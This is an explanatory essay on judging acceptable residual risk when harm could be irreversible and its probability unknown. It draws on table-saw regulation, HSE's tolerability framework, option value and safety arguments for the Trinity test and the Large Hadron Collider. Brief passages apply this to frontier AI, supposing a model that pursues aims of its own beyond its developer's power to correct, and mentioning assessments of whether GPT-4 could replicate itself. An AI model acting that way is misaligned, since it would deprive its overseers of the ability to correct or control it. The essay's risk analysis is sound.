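# Acceptable residual risk when harm could be irreversible

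## What residual risk is and why someone must accept it

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Every product carries some, so engineers, regulators and courts ask whether people should accept the risk that is left. Usually they estimate how often harm will happen and count on being able to fix the product if the estimate is wrong. They cannot rely on either when the harm could be permanent and nobody knows how likely it is. One current example is the release of a highly capable AI model whose developers cannot be sure what it will do.

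### A saw, its guard and what the guard leaves

A table saw has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat table. The operator pushes wood into the blade by hand, which brings their fingers close to the teeth. The spinning blade is the *hazard*, something with the potential to cause harm. *Risk* combines the chance that a hazard causes a given harm with how bad that harm is. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes the two in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It treats a hazard as part of the nature of the thing, while the risk also depends on how people come into contact with it. A saw locked in a shed poses almost no risk, even though its blade is the same.

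The international standards bodies ISO and IEC break down the chance of harm further in *Safety aspects* (2014), their joint guide for people who write safety standards. That chance depends on exposure to the hazard, whether something goes wrong, and whether the person can then avoid or limit the harm. For the saw, that means how long hands spend near the blade, how often a board jerks or a hand slips, and whether anything stops the blade in time.

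ISO and IEC also rank the possible safeguards. Designers should first try to remove the hazard from the design, then fit guards, and only then rely on instructions. This is because a design feature tends to keep working, whereas people defeat guards and ignore manuals. A saw maker can do little to remove the hazard, because the blade has to cut. So manufacturers fit a guard around the blade and a riving knife behind it, a curved plate that stops the two halves of the board from closing on the blade and jerking out of the operator's control.

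*Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), estimates the risk that remains with table-saw blade guards. In January 2010 the industry's voluntary standard began requiring a newer, modular guard. American emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries that year and 30,000 in 2021, when about 10 million saws were in use. An earlier CPSC study had suggested that the new guard might lower the risk, but the national figures show no statistically significant fall in injuries, per year or per saw. One likely reason is that users take the guard off to see the cut better or to make cuts that it blocks. The manufacturers' trade group analysed 299 accidents and found that 35 percent involved saws with the new guard, and that more than half of those users had removed it before the injury.

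Those injuries are the saw's residual risk, which CPSC estimates at about 30 emergency-treated injuries a year for every 10,000 saws. In 2017, roughly one injury in nine was an amputation, or about one amputation for every 2,900 saws in use. These figures are inexact, but their order of magnitude is not in doubt. The 2017 estimate was 26,500 injuries in a special study and 31,300 in the regular hospital surveillance, a difference just within the surveillance system's margin of error.

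A better safeguard is a saw that senses a finger on the blade and stops or retracts the blade within moments. When CPSC tested two such saws, the blade cut between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres into a probe that stood in for a finger. The agency proposed a legal limit of 3.5 millimetres. UL, a testing and standards company, had placed the boundary between a simple cut and a complicated one at 4 millimetres below the surface of the skin, and CPSC subtracted half a millimetre for the outer layer of skin, which the probe lacks. Even this strict proposal allowed a residual risk, a cut that heals without much trouble, and someone had to decide that this much injury was acceptable.

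### Tolerating a risk and accepting it

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It rules out an *unacceptable* risk whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A *broadly acceptable* risk is so low that regulators do not normally ask for further reduction. Between them lies the *tolerable* risk, one that people are willing to live with for the sake of benefits, provided that it is properly controlled. (HSE attaches figures to the boundaries only for risks of death.)

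HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risk from "acceptable" risk, whereas ISO and IEC treat the two words as synonyms. A society can tolerate a chemical works because it wants the chemicals, even if the family living beside the fence would never agree to the risk without reservation. HSE's usage is more careful because it makes clear that toleration has conditions. HSE considers a risk tolerable only if it has been properly assessed using the best available science, the residual risk is kept as low as reasonably practicable, and there are periodic reviews in case knowledge or technology has changed. The framework dates from 1988, and HSE still uses it with its principles unchanged.

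### Why the standard is not zero

Bill Callaghan, who chaired the commission that oversaw HSE, said at the launch of the 2001 document that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated", as EHS Today reported in *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*. The first of these two claims, that risks cannot be eliminated, is easy to defend. British law qualifies many safety duties with "so far as is reasonably practicable" because nobody can guarantee absolute safety, so nobody could fulfil an unqualified duty.

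The "should not" depends on what people would lose. HSE's example is electricity, which kills a number of people every year but saves many more by lighting and heating homes and running life-support machines. It also depends on what people would do instead. In CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*, a commissioner who backed the saw rule described giving up a table saw after too many close calls, then making long cuts with a circular saw and homemade jigs. The commissioner's risk from table saws fell to zero, but it is harder to tell whether the total risk fell.

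If some risk must remain, measurement alone cannot determine how much is acceptable. The first edition of the ISO/IEC guide separated evaluating the risk from judging the safety, and the later history of the saw rule shows that the judgment can change even when the agency presents no new evaluation. In 2023 CPSC estimated that the rule would prevent or reduce the severity of about 49,000 medically treated injuries a year, with annual net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. The commissioners voted three to one to publish the proposal. In September 2025 the agency withdrew it in a notice that contains no new injury count or cost estimate (Federal Register, 2025).

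*CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports the chairman's explanation that the agency would no longer prioritize rules that did not reasonably advance safety and that imposed unnecessary costs, restricted consumer choice or reduced competition. Part of the disagreement may be about whether such rules work. Much of it seems to be about how to weigh finger injuries against prices and choice, which better injury data would not settle.

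Values can also lead a regulator to take more action than the risk figures alone would justify. In the late 1990s the average annual risk of death to the British public from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which HSE would ordinarily regard as broadly acceptable. HSE took enforcement action anyway, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and exposing their tenants, often young people, to a higher risk than the average.

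People can accept a risk without announcing it. When CPSC withdrew its rule, it decided to leave the risk in place, though that did not make the injuries acceptable to the people who would suffer them. Engineers in safety-critical industries prefer to name who is responsible for such a decision. They write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of how this practice could apply to AI, describes the "risk owner" who must either accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

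### What ordinary product safety falls back on

If the risk owner misjudges the risk of a saw, the mistake becomes known. Hospitals record the injuries, and CPSC can estimate a year's injuries nationwide from a sample of 655 cases. A manufacturer can then recall and repair a defective model, insurers and courts can make someone pay the injured, and the next edition of the standard can require better protection.

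British practice is similar. After several fatal accidents with tower cranes, HSE investigated, ran experiments on the mechanical failures, issued safety alerts and worked with the industry to revise the British Standard for using the cranes. The 2005 accident at the Buncefield oil depot injured more than 40 people and cost an estimated £1 billion. The inquiry led to new principles for managing such sites, which require company boards to be involved in safety. HSE has also responded to new evidence about a hazard that people thought they understood. When the fume from welding ordinary low-carbon steel was linked to cancer in 2018, it changed its guidance and sent out inspectors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that safety-critical fields stay safe by preserving ways to report, contest, learn and recover, not by eliminating mistakes.

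This may be a little generous to the system, because correction can be very slow. People associated with the maker of a finger-sensing saw petitioned CPSC for a rule in 2003, and the agency dropped the idea twenty-two years later. Correction also comes too late for the person already hurt, since payment can't restore a lost finger. The system can fix the product for the next user, but only if there is a next user and the maker is still able to change the product.

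When a harm is irreversible and large enough, a recall comes too late and compensation restores nothing. When its probability is *unknown*, meaning that the evidence does not fix it or fixes it only within a wide range, regulators have no reliable estimate of the risk. A regulator who does not know how often a new saw will injure people can allow a few thousand sales and count the injuries. One who faces a permanent harm of known and tiny probability can at least compare it with other risks. If the harm is irreversible and its probability is also unknown, the regulator has no reliable figure to compare and cannot safely get one in the ordinary way, by letting some failures happen. HSE holds that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper on autonomous robots, likewise hold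 that a low probability does not make an irreversible harm acceptable, while fairly frequent failures may be tolerable if they are contained and easy to repair. Without some lower limit on probability, though, refusing irreversible harms however unlikely they are would forbid nearly everything, because almost any activity has a minute chance of ending in catastrophe.

### Alignment, frontier models and deployment

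An AI *model* is a computer program. Most current models learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *alignment* as a model's tendency to act in ways that fit what people intend, what they value or the norms they hold. Those people may be its developers, its users or society as a whole. *Alignment uncertainty* means not knowing whether a model will pursue the aims its developers intend in every situation it meets. One source is training, because a model can learn a goal that fits its training data and then apply it wrongly in new circumstances. *Deployment* means putting a system into operational use, where real users can reach it.

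Some AI risks fit the ordinary pattern fairly well. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, partly to make them refuse harmful requests, but this can also make a model more likely to flatter its users. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives the added flattery as an example of a residual risk that the risk owner may choose to accept. If accepting it turns out to be a mistake, users complain and the developer can retrain the model. If a frontier model pursued aims of its own, its developer might not get the chance to correct the mistake.

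There is also no settled way to decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable overall. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and often don't specify how to judge them together. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to judge the residual risk acceptable, but van Lier and colleagues point out that it does not fully determine the principles for that judgment. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They may impose useless rules if they act before strong evidence exists, or allow serious harm if they wait.

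People who have to decide anyway can use several rules, three of which have been especially influential. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), they reduce a risk until reducing it further would take a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the gain. The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible harm. People who decide by expected value multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

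## What makes a harm irreversible

Many environmental laws give special weight to irreversible harm. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any irreversible commitment of resources that a proposed project would involve. But "irreversible" has several meanings, and the broadest covers everything anyone does.

### Whether every act is irreversible

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that because time runs only one way, every loss is irreversible in some sense. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government builds a highway in May, the land can't be used for anything else that month, even if a later government removes the road.

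Regulators care about the effects of acts rather than the acts themselves. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, the economists Fisher and Krutilla (1983) ask whether the consequences of a decision can be repaired. A manufacturer who produces too much this month can produce less next month and lose almost nothing. In Yellowstone National Park, the geysers can attract visitors, or power companies can use the hot water underground to generate electricity. If Congress protects the geysers and the country later needs the electricity, Congress can repeal the law. But if power companies draw off the hot water, the pressure underground eventually falls, the geysers stop, and no known technique restarts them. Both decisions use up time, but only generating power permanently rules out the alternative.

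Permanence is a weak reason for caution unless the harm is also serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein notes, but nobody proposes special precautions against it.

### Four senses of the word

In the strictest useful sense, a harm is irreversible if nobody has a realistic way of restoring the earlier state within a period that matters. Requiring restoration to be physically impossible would be too strict, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble an extinct humanity down to the last atom, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

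More often, people could undo a harm, but only with a great deal of money, time or effort. An old forest may grow back after loggers clear it, but Fisher and Krutilla note that this can take centuries, because one community of plants and animals has to succeed another. Engineers can dismantle a dam, but the silt behind it remains. Reversibility in this sense is a matter of degree. In *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm compares it to cleaning up spilled flour. Most of the flour comes off the floor easily, but the last particle is almost impossible to find. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the harm people can remove, and what that would take, than whether they can restore everything.

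A harm can be hard to reverse even when undoing it is technically possible. In a case that Sunstein discusses, Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, argued that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once they have built it. An environmental study that arrives after construction has begun may therefore change nothing.

A third kind of irreversibility is the loss of something that nothing can replace. If tigers die out, neither money nor another species can make up for them. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable, meaning that people don't value them on the same scale as money. People will still pay only a limited amount to protect a species, so these goods are not infinitely valuable. Fisher and Krutilla compare a restored wilderness to a copy of a great painting, which may satisfy most visitors to a museum but not a collector. Whether something is irreplaceable therefore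 depends partly on who is judging, and even when engineers could repair the damage, someone may still consider what was lost irreplaceable.

Finally, a harm can take away the power to correct anything later. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the destruction of humanity's long-term potential an *existential catastrophe*. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), he explained this potential as the value of the best futures that humanity could realistically reach. His book of the same name (Ord, 2020) includes among existential catastrophes human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia in which civilisation survives with little or nothing of value.

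Greaves tests Ord's definition on a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. A good future remains possible, so on a literal reading humanity has kept its potential. Greaves thinks this would still be an existential catastrophe, because a good future has become so unlikely, and prefers to define such catastrophes by how much expected value they destroy. That seems right, because people with a 1 percent chance of correcting a mistake have lost nearly all of their power to correct it.

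A harm can be irreversible without being catastrophic. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes a separate principle for each kind of harm. Regulators should pay to keep their options open when a harm may be irreversible, and take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. Ord's examples are both irreversible and catastrophic.

### A death, a species, an organism and a model

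A death is physically impossible to undo, and the person who died is irreplaceable. But other people can usually still correct the mistake that caused it, as HSE did after the tower-crane accidents. Fisher and Krutilla make a similar distinction for animals. A species that can still breed survives the death of one member, but the death of the last mating pair destroys the genetic information the species needs to continue.

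Nobody can yet bring back an extinct species. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that scientists may one day be able to recreate one, which would make reversing extinction a question of cost. Even then, the recreated animals would lack the history that some people value, and perhaps the habitat as well. Extinction also removes possibilities that nobody has noticed. Fisher and Krutilla describe a wild perennial relative of corn that botanists discovered in a remote part of Mexico where developers planned to build. Because a perennial crop needs no yearly replanting, a successful hybrid might save American farmers about $4 billion a year, a figure that Fisher and Krutilla call highly conjectural. If the developers had built there before the botanists arrived, the plant might have been lost before anyone knew it could be useful.

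A released organism may be easy to remove at first and nearly impossible to remove later. If a foreign insect escapes into one field, people can perhaps destroy it cheaply, but the cost climbs once it spreads. Unlike a few grains of flour left on the floor, which do no harm, a few surviving insects can breed and restore the whole population. The lasting damage depends on how the organism affects the rest of the ecosystem. Hawaii accounts for about two-thirds of recent extinctions in the United States, which Fisher and Krutilla attribute to forest clearing and introduced species.

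An AI model's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies that other people download, and deleting most of them achieves little if one survives. Like releasing an insect, publishing weights is irreversible, but it may or may not lead to irreversible harm. Publication itself destroys nothing irreplaceable. The developer loses the power to withdraw or repair the model, but other people keep whatever defences they have. If criminals use the model to find flaws in software, for example, programmers can still fix the flaws. Publication would threaten the kind of loss that Ord describes only if the model could do something that left nobody able to respond.

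### Delay can be irreversible too

Suppose a new heart medicine would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a regulator spends an extra year checking it for a rare side effect. If the medicine turns out to be safe, about 1,000 people will have died during that year whom it would have saved. Their deaths are as irreversible as deaths from the side effect would have been, but they are harder to see because nobody can say which patients the medicine would have saved.

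Preventing one environmental harm can cause another. Sunstein describes an exception that American courts made to their usual readiness to stop projects that might damage the environment. If a court blocks a logging road that foresters need to remove diseased trees, the infection may spread through the national forests. Similarly, replacing coal with nuclear power reduces one lasting danger but may increase another. Such cases underlie Sunstein's objection, in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), to strong versions of the precautionary principle.

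Deaths that occur while a drug regulator waits to approve a medicine are irreversible, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts such deaths against delay even in a model of when to launch superintelligence. But mistakenly waiting differs from mistakenly approving, because the regulator can still approve the medicine next year and save the people who need it from then on. A year's delay therefore usually loses only that year's benefits. This depends on the opportunity still being there, and *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that it may not be. For example, a vaccine approved after an epidemic has passed saves few people.

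### The value of keeping a choice open

If both action and delay can cause permanent losses, a decision-maker needs some way to compare them. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher proposed one in a 1974 paper, using the choice between preserving a redwood forest and letting loggers clear it. The authorities do not know how much people will value the forest in future. If they preserve it for now, they can still allow logging once they know more, but if they let loggers clear it, they cannot act on what they later learn about its value. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should count this loss of flexibility against logging.

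Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example of a ring road that might destroy public forests around Paris. Planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. This holds even for planners who care only about expected value, because the average omits *option value*, the extra worth of a choice that leaves people free to act on what they learn later.

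Arrow, Fisher and Henry established this result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits proportional to the amount invested. Later economists argued that it often fails when people can choose how much to invest and benefits are not proportional. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that it holds widely even then, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

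A small example shows how option value works. Suppose an irreversible action has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, and that it gains 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is not. Waiting reduces the gain to 8. If waiting also reveals whether the action is safe, the decision-maker can go ahead only if it is.

| Choice | Result if safe (95%) | Result if unsafe (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
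| Act now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, act only if safe | 8 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, act anyway | 8 | −100 | 2.6 |

Acting now has a positive expected value, so it is better than never acting, but waiting to learn the truth is better still, with an expected value of 0.95 × 8, or 7.6. If the decision-maker learns nothing by waiting, however, they face the same 5 percent chance of losing 100 for a smaller gain. The expected value then falls to 2.6, which is lower than that of acting now.

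Real tests fall between these extremes. Suppose a test catches a fraction *q* of unsafe cases and never raises a false alarm, and the decision-maker acts whenever it finds nothing wrong. The safe cases still contribute 7.6 to the expected value, while the unsafe cases that the test misses subtract 0.05 × 100 × (1 − *q*), or 5(1 − *q*). The expected value of waiting is therefore 2.6 + 5*q*, which exceeds 4.5 only if the test catches more than 38 percent of unsafe cases. If it also wrongly blocked 10 percent of safe cases, it would have to catch more than 53 percent of unsafe ones.

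Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, measure option value as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. With a perfect test, that is 7.6 minus 2.6, or 5. The OECD instead subtracts the value of the best commitment available now, which gives 7.6 minus 4.5, or 3.1. The two figures differ by 1.9, the expected loss from delay. Fisher and Hanemann's measure makes it easier to see why acting now can be right even when option value is positive. For example, a test that catches 20 percent of unsafe cases has an option value of 1, which is less than the 1.9 lost by waiting.

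Whether to wait depends on how permanent the loss is and how likely an unsafe outcome is. If the decision-maker could act now, discover the danger and undo most of the damage, so that the loss was 10 instead of 100, acting now would be worth 9, which is more than waiting even for a perfect test. With the original loss of 100, acting now would be better than waiting for a perfect test if the chance of an unsafe outcome were below about 2 percent.

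Irreversibility is a reason to wait only to the extent that the decision-maker can learn something by waiting or would lose little by it. If waiting reduced the gain from 10 to 9.9, a test that caught 2 percent of unsafe cases would justify the delay. If the decision-maker would lose nothing and learn nothing by waiting, they would be no better or worse off. Arrow and Fisher did not think that irreversible actions were always wrong. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives much the same rule for businesses, which should invest only when deferring a project costs more than the information from waiting is worth.

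It is less certain how much this changes real decisions. The OECD found few studies that estimate option value for environmental policy. In one of them, Bulte and colleagues (2002) concluded that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's tropical forests justified preserving more of them. But option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

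It can also be hard to tell which choice keeps options open. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, argued for early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions because they would give us the option to slow warming more cheaply later. Others used the same reasoning to argue for delay, because a country that builds expensive equipment to cut emissions cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. Choosing between these arguments requires some estimate of the losses on each side. Sunstein, who describes both, thinks the likely losses from warming are large enough to justify the investment.

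Sometimes people can learn only by acting. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast to be worth extracting. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development, though how much depends on how many wells it takes. They think environmental questions are usually different, since biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Medical researchers use both methods, testing a drug in the laboratory before giving it to a limited number of patients. A trial makes sense when its failure would harm few people and researchers could still stop. People would have no second chance after an existential catastrophe, so *The Precipice* calls for foresight instead of trial and error. Waiting can help with such risks only if people can find evidence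 of the danger without causing the catastrophe.

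## Deciding when the probability is unknown

The comparison between acting now and waiting assumed a 5 percent chance that the action was unsafe. Often nobody has such a figure, and sometimes nobody has even thought of the thing that will go wrong.

### Known chances, ranges and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities by where they come from. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six because a die has six equal faces. An insurer has to work out the chance that a house will burn down by counting fires among thousands of similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there is no large group of similar decisions to count. The manufacturer has to make an estimate and then judge how far to trust it.

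Knight called measurable chances "risk" and unmeasurable ones "uncertainty". He thought the difference was one of degree, since no two houses are identical and few decisions are completely unlike all others. Safety regulators use "risk" more broadly, to include chances that nobody can measure.

The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one in three, while the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two in three. Ellsberg asked people which bets they would take for a prize of $100. Most preferred a bet on red to a bet on black, which suggests that they thought red was more likely. But most also preferred a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which suggests that they thought black was more likely, so no set of probabilities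 fits both choices.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that choices favoring known probabilities over unknown ones were deliberate and orderly. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice they violated, made such choices himself. People seem to care about how well they know a probability as well as how large it is.

Ellsberg's players know that every ball is red, black or yellow. HSE uses the word *ignorance* for people who are unaware of something that affects the outcome, as the players would be if the urn also held a green ball without their knowing. It uses *uncertainty* when people know what matters but cannot say precisely how likely or how bad the harm is. They can then do more research, or recalculate the risk with different assumptions to see which ones make a difference. Ignorance is harder to reduce because nobody knows which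 assumption to change. HSE tries to reduce it by consulting people from many disciplines and publishing its thinking early, so that outsiders might notice what it missed.

### Why unknown does not mean small or fifty-fifty

A danger can be large even if nobody has seen it happen. HSE does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it accepts that finding nothing after a long and thorough search may be informative. The statistics article *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where residents are asked about burglary and nobody reports one. If 99 percent of residents answered, burglary is at least rare, but if only 10 percent did, it is much harder to tell.

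Calling an unknown chance fifty-fifty is tempting but unreliable, because the answer can depend on how people list the possibilities. Knight thought that someone who knew only that an urn held red and black balls would have to bet as though the colours were equally likely. That does little damage in a small bet on two colours. But suppose nobody knows whether a new chemical plant will explode. If the list is "explodes" and "does not explode", equal chances give a 50 percent risk. If someone divides the explosions into those caused by overheating and those caused by a leak, equal chances give a 67 percent risk, even though nothing about the plant has changed.

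A single probability also doesn't show how much people could learn. Two people may both put the chance of heads at 50 percent, one because they know the coin is fair and the other because they know nothing about a coin that may be bent. Ten heads in a row would give only the second person good reason to raise their estimate, so trial tosses have option value only for that person.

Some philosophers therefore represent such beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes this approach. Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. In the earlier example of an irreversible action, waiting for a perfect test was better than acting now if the chance of an unsafe outcome was above about 2 percent, so a decision-maker who knows that the chance is between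 3 and 20 percent should wait. If the range is 0.1 to 20 percent, the decision depends on how the decision-maker uses the range. Some people average over it, while others go by its worst end.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares releasing a new AI model to a taxi driver offering to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save the passengers five minutes at a 1 percent risk of death. Häggström points out that nobody has a reliable figure for the corresponding risk with AI models.

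*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and treats the difference in evidence as one of degree. The engineers who warned about the shuttle had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert estimates. That seems right, and it means that the lack of a firm probability doesn't justify treating the probability as zero. But rough estimates are safer to use in some decisions than in others. Knight observed that someone who makes many uncertain decisions can expect some of the errors to cancel out. He made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life, because no later success can make up for the loss.

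### When the safety argument may be wrong

Sometimes experts do offer a firm number, and a very small one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The reader also has to allow for the possibility that the argument is flawed:

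chance of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

In the example, the argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand.

| The argument is | Chance of this | Risk of disaster in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
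| Sound | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |
| Flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total, but checking the argument for mistakes could change it a great deal. The possible flaw matters much less for ordinary risks, where the same allowance might only raise an estimate of 10 percent to 10.001 percent.

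The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many papers with serious mistakes are never retracted. In hospitals, where errors can be fatal, staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. Neither figure is strong evidence of how often physicists make mistakes in a safety report, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be more reliable.

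"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in an argument about risk into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. An error of calculation lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on an error of theory. He worked from the rate at which the planet loses heat, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay supplies more. Checking his sums could not have corrected this error, because it came from ignorance in HSE's sense.

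If a middling estimate is flawed, the true risk could just as well be lower as higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can overstate the risk by at most one in a billion, while it can understate it by far more. Another objection is that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so holding the pencil is as likely to cause disaster as dropping it.

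A more serious difficulty is the risk of harm if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest figure to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If that risk were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in the example would be about two in a billion. If it were one in ten, the total would be one in ten thousand. The formula shows that people need this figure, but they have to estimate it by other means.

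### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues working on the atomic bomb that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would go on to direct the bomb's design, took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Compton later said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

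*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Hans Bethe, the project's chief theorist, estimated that a bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, though nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a secret report the following year. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Since the three had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, they deliberately assumed it happened very readily. Even so, they found the losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell at higher temperatures.

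The physicists end their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, but called for more research. The comparison is fair, except that the physicists wrote their report after the Trinity test, so it can't show exactly what the people in charge knew on the day of the test.

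There was little doubt that a fire needs to gain more energy than it loses, but it was less certain that the physicists had considered every reaction. They had left out the one in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. The omission made no difference to whether the air would ignite, but by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled that carbon's share in the atmosphere.

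A similar omission did matter in 1954, when the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, at the same laboratory, neglected a reaction in one kind of lithium. According to Ord and colleagues, the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The ignition argument withstood later checks partly because it had a margin for error. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion and found that it happens less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. Pessimistic assumptions like this one lower the risk if an argument is flawed, because it can contain some mistakes and still reach the right conclusion.

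### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. Some critics feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, points out that CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the prediction that any such black hole would evaporate. Physicists broadly accept this prediction, but nobody had observed the evaporation directly.

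CERN then commissioned a second review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which added arguments that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit the Earth at least as hard as the collider's protons hit each other. This has happened often enough to match the collider's whole planned programme about 100,000 times over, and the Earth has survived.

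But a natural cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so anything it creates flies on at high speed and might pass through the Earth. Two collider beams that meet head-on could produce something slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues reply that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth anyway. A neutral one would stop inside an extremely dense star, such as a white dwarf or a neutron star, and astronomers can see that such stars survive.

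Ord and colleagues praised this use of several arguments, each of which still supports the conclusion if the one before it fails, but they did not think it settled the matter. Suppose people would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiments. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destruction if it were flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they knew of no argument for a figure that low.

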